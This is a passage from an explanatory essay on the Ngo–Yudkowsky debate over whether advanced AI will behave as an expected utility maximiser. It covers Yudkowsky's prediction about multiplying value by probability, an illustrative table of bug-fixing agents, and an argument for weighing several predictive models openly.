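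Ngo replied that the original argument had a hidden premise, that nothing else would come along first and make it much less relevant, and that the argument was wrong once this premise was included. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly.

Yudkowsky could also claim some credit for an earlier prediction. In a conversation with Ngo earlier that month, he said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains, while he himself had expected general methods to carry over between them. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, supported his view, but it had generalised further, and with a simpler design, than even he had argued.

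Ngo concluded that powerful abstractions predictably apply less well to the messy real world than their supporters expect. Yudkowsky answered that knowing the world is messy isn't much use unless you can tell which way the mess will push events. He accepted that another surprising revolution could come before AGI, but compared counting on one with particular benefits to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

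The precedent is a reason to judge three things separately about coherence arguments: whether the reasoning is valid, whether advanced systems will closely fit the mathematics, and whether something else will matter more first. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the reasoning is valid, 80% sure that the systems will closely fit the mathematics if it is, and 70% sure that nothing else will matter more first if both hold. She should then be only about 53% sure of a forecast that needs all three. If she checks the proof and becomes certain of the reasoning, her confidence rises to just 56%. These percentages are invented, but in practice, too, most of the doubt is about the second and third questions.

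Coherence might turn out to matter less than expected because incoherent systems do serious damage first, so a surprise would not necessarily be good news. A neglected argument can also become relevant late. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is starting to speed up its own development, although people still direct the work.

Even with a correct general theory, people may not be able to predict when things will happen. Yudkowsky admits that in 2014 he didn't foresee that computers would master the board game Go within two years, though the rules of Go are simple and completely known. Expected utility theory doesn't help people work out how much thinking a problem requires or what existing methods could do with more computing power, both of which he thinks are very hard to estimate.

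### The prediction Yudkowsky did make

When Ngo kept asking, Yudkowsky offered an advance prediction about an AI made of a large mass of layers and trained until it starts to solve lots of novel problems. He said that, by default, such an AI would usually place weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible courses of events. It would then roughly multiply these weights to decide how to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

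This prediction goes beyond common sense because it specifies multiplication. Suppose software agents have time for only one of two plans, A or B, and each plan has some chance of fixing a certain number of equally important bugs. One agent multiplies the number of bugs by the chance of success, as Yudkowsky predicts. Another adds the number of bugs to 40 times the chance of success. A third squares the chance before multiplying, like Buchak's cautious agent.

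| Plan A | Plan B | Agent that multiplies | Agent that adds | Agent that squares the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bugs, 50% | 20 bugs, 10% | A | A | A |
| 8 bugs, 50% | 20 bugs, 30% | B | B | A |
| 2 bugs, 50% | 5 bugs, 30% | B | A | A |

All three agents want to fix more bugs, prefer better odds, and combine the two when they choose. Yudkowsky's everyday examples of people wanting things and expecting things to happen fit all three equally well. An experimenter needs choices like those in the last two rows to tell the agents apart. She also needs some knowledge of their goals, because she has to know that they care about bugs and value each one equally.

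Today's systems may not be capable enough to test the prediction. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that nobody would reach AGI just by adding more layers to such a model. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he and Ngo return to whether systems like GPT could keep learning deeper patterns until they matched human understanding, and Yudkowsky agrees that this is open to doubt. He could reasonably have said that GPT-3 wasn't capable enough to test the prediction.

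It is now harder to argue that existing models are too shallow to count as tests of the theory. Some can finish programming tasks that take skilled people 16 hours or more, which on any ordinary reading is solving lots of novel problems. If a defender of the theory still excludes these models, the models' successes can't count as evidence for it either.

If they do count, the results so far are mixed. One small reasoning model weighted payoffs by their probabilities almost exactly. But other models changed their decisions about patients when researchers reminded them of their own probability estimates, which is evidence against the prediction.

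Another participant asked whether the success of reinforcement learning should count as evidence, since it is more or less an engineering version of expected utility theory. Ngo wasn't sure. That success shows that developers can produce capable systems by training them to earn as much reward as possible on average, but not that the trained systems themselves maximise anything, just as natural selection for leaving offspring doesn't show that animals want to have as many as they can.

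Ngo thought an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might instead reason in very general and powerful ways over that time, but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month because nobody had trained it in long-term memory. He called this losing coherence, though it differs from violating the axioms. Yudkowsky replied that, as he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then coped with about 4,000. He wouldn't have been surprised by another factor of ten.

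This stems from a disagreement about how skills are related. Yudkowsky thinks that a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it never sees one in training, and that many apparently different tasks are related in the same way. Ngo expects more of them to need separate training. Researchers could test this by training an agent to divide a budget sensibly between software projects, then having it run a chemistry laboratory for a month. The result would support Yudkowsky if the agent weighed value and probability just as well in the laboratory, and Ngo if it had to learn the skill again.

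Because Yudkowsky said "usually" and "roughly", a few odd choices wouldn't refute his prediction. It would become much less plausible if several generations of AI systems solved more and more problems unlike those in their training, but came no closer to allocating resources according to value multiplied by probability. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which problems count as novel, what the systems value and how large an error to allow. They should also look for a hidden purpose behind the apparent mistakes, as Wentworth would with a bacterium, and accept the result if they don't find one.

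### Several models at once

Yudkowsky warned that people who reject expected utility theory will end up relying on other theories without saying so. Bales recommends using several theories openly. He points out that advanced AI is in many ways unprecedented, so any model of it will be simplified, will probably miss something important and may be completely misleading. He calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". Each can provide a little evidence about what to expect, and people can use several without deciding which one is true.

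One model he suggests is *predictive processing*, a theory from cognitive science in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain either revises it or acts to make it come true. *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* proposes another model, in which humans and animals have many learned values rather than a single fixed utility function. Each value influences decisions most strongly in situations like those where it was rewarded in the past. This model is based on humans, whom Yudkowsky cites as evidence for expected utility.

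The system described earlier learned to buy supplies at ordinary prices and then faces a war in which prices rise twentyfold. If it resembles an expected utility maximiser, it should keep trading off cost against delay consistently, and buy less of whatever it can do without. If its values depend on context, it may behave erratically, because nothing in its training resembles these prices. In game theory, the suppliers matter too, because they may work out how much the system is willing to pay and charge accordingly. A company that considered all three possibilities would test the system on extreme prices before relying on it, and keep the system's spending limits secret.

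A drawback of using more models, as Ngo's argument about hindsight shows, is that it becomes easier to find one that fits whatever has happened. People can guard against this by writing down each model's predictions before running the test, and by trusting a model less when it fails. The models may also share mistakes, because most of them were developed to explain humans and other animals. Until someone has checked them against AI systems as well, their agreement about an AI system is weaker evidence than it seems.
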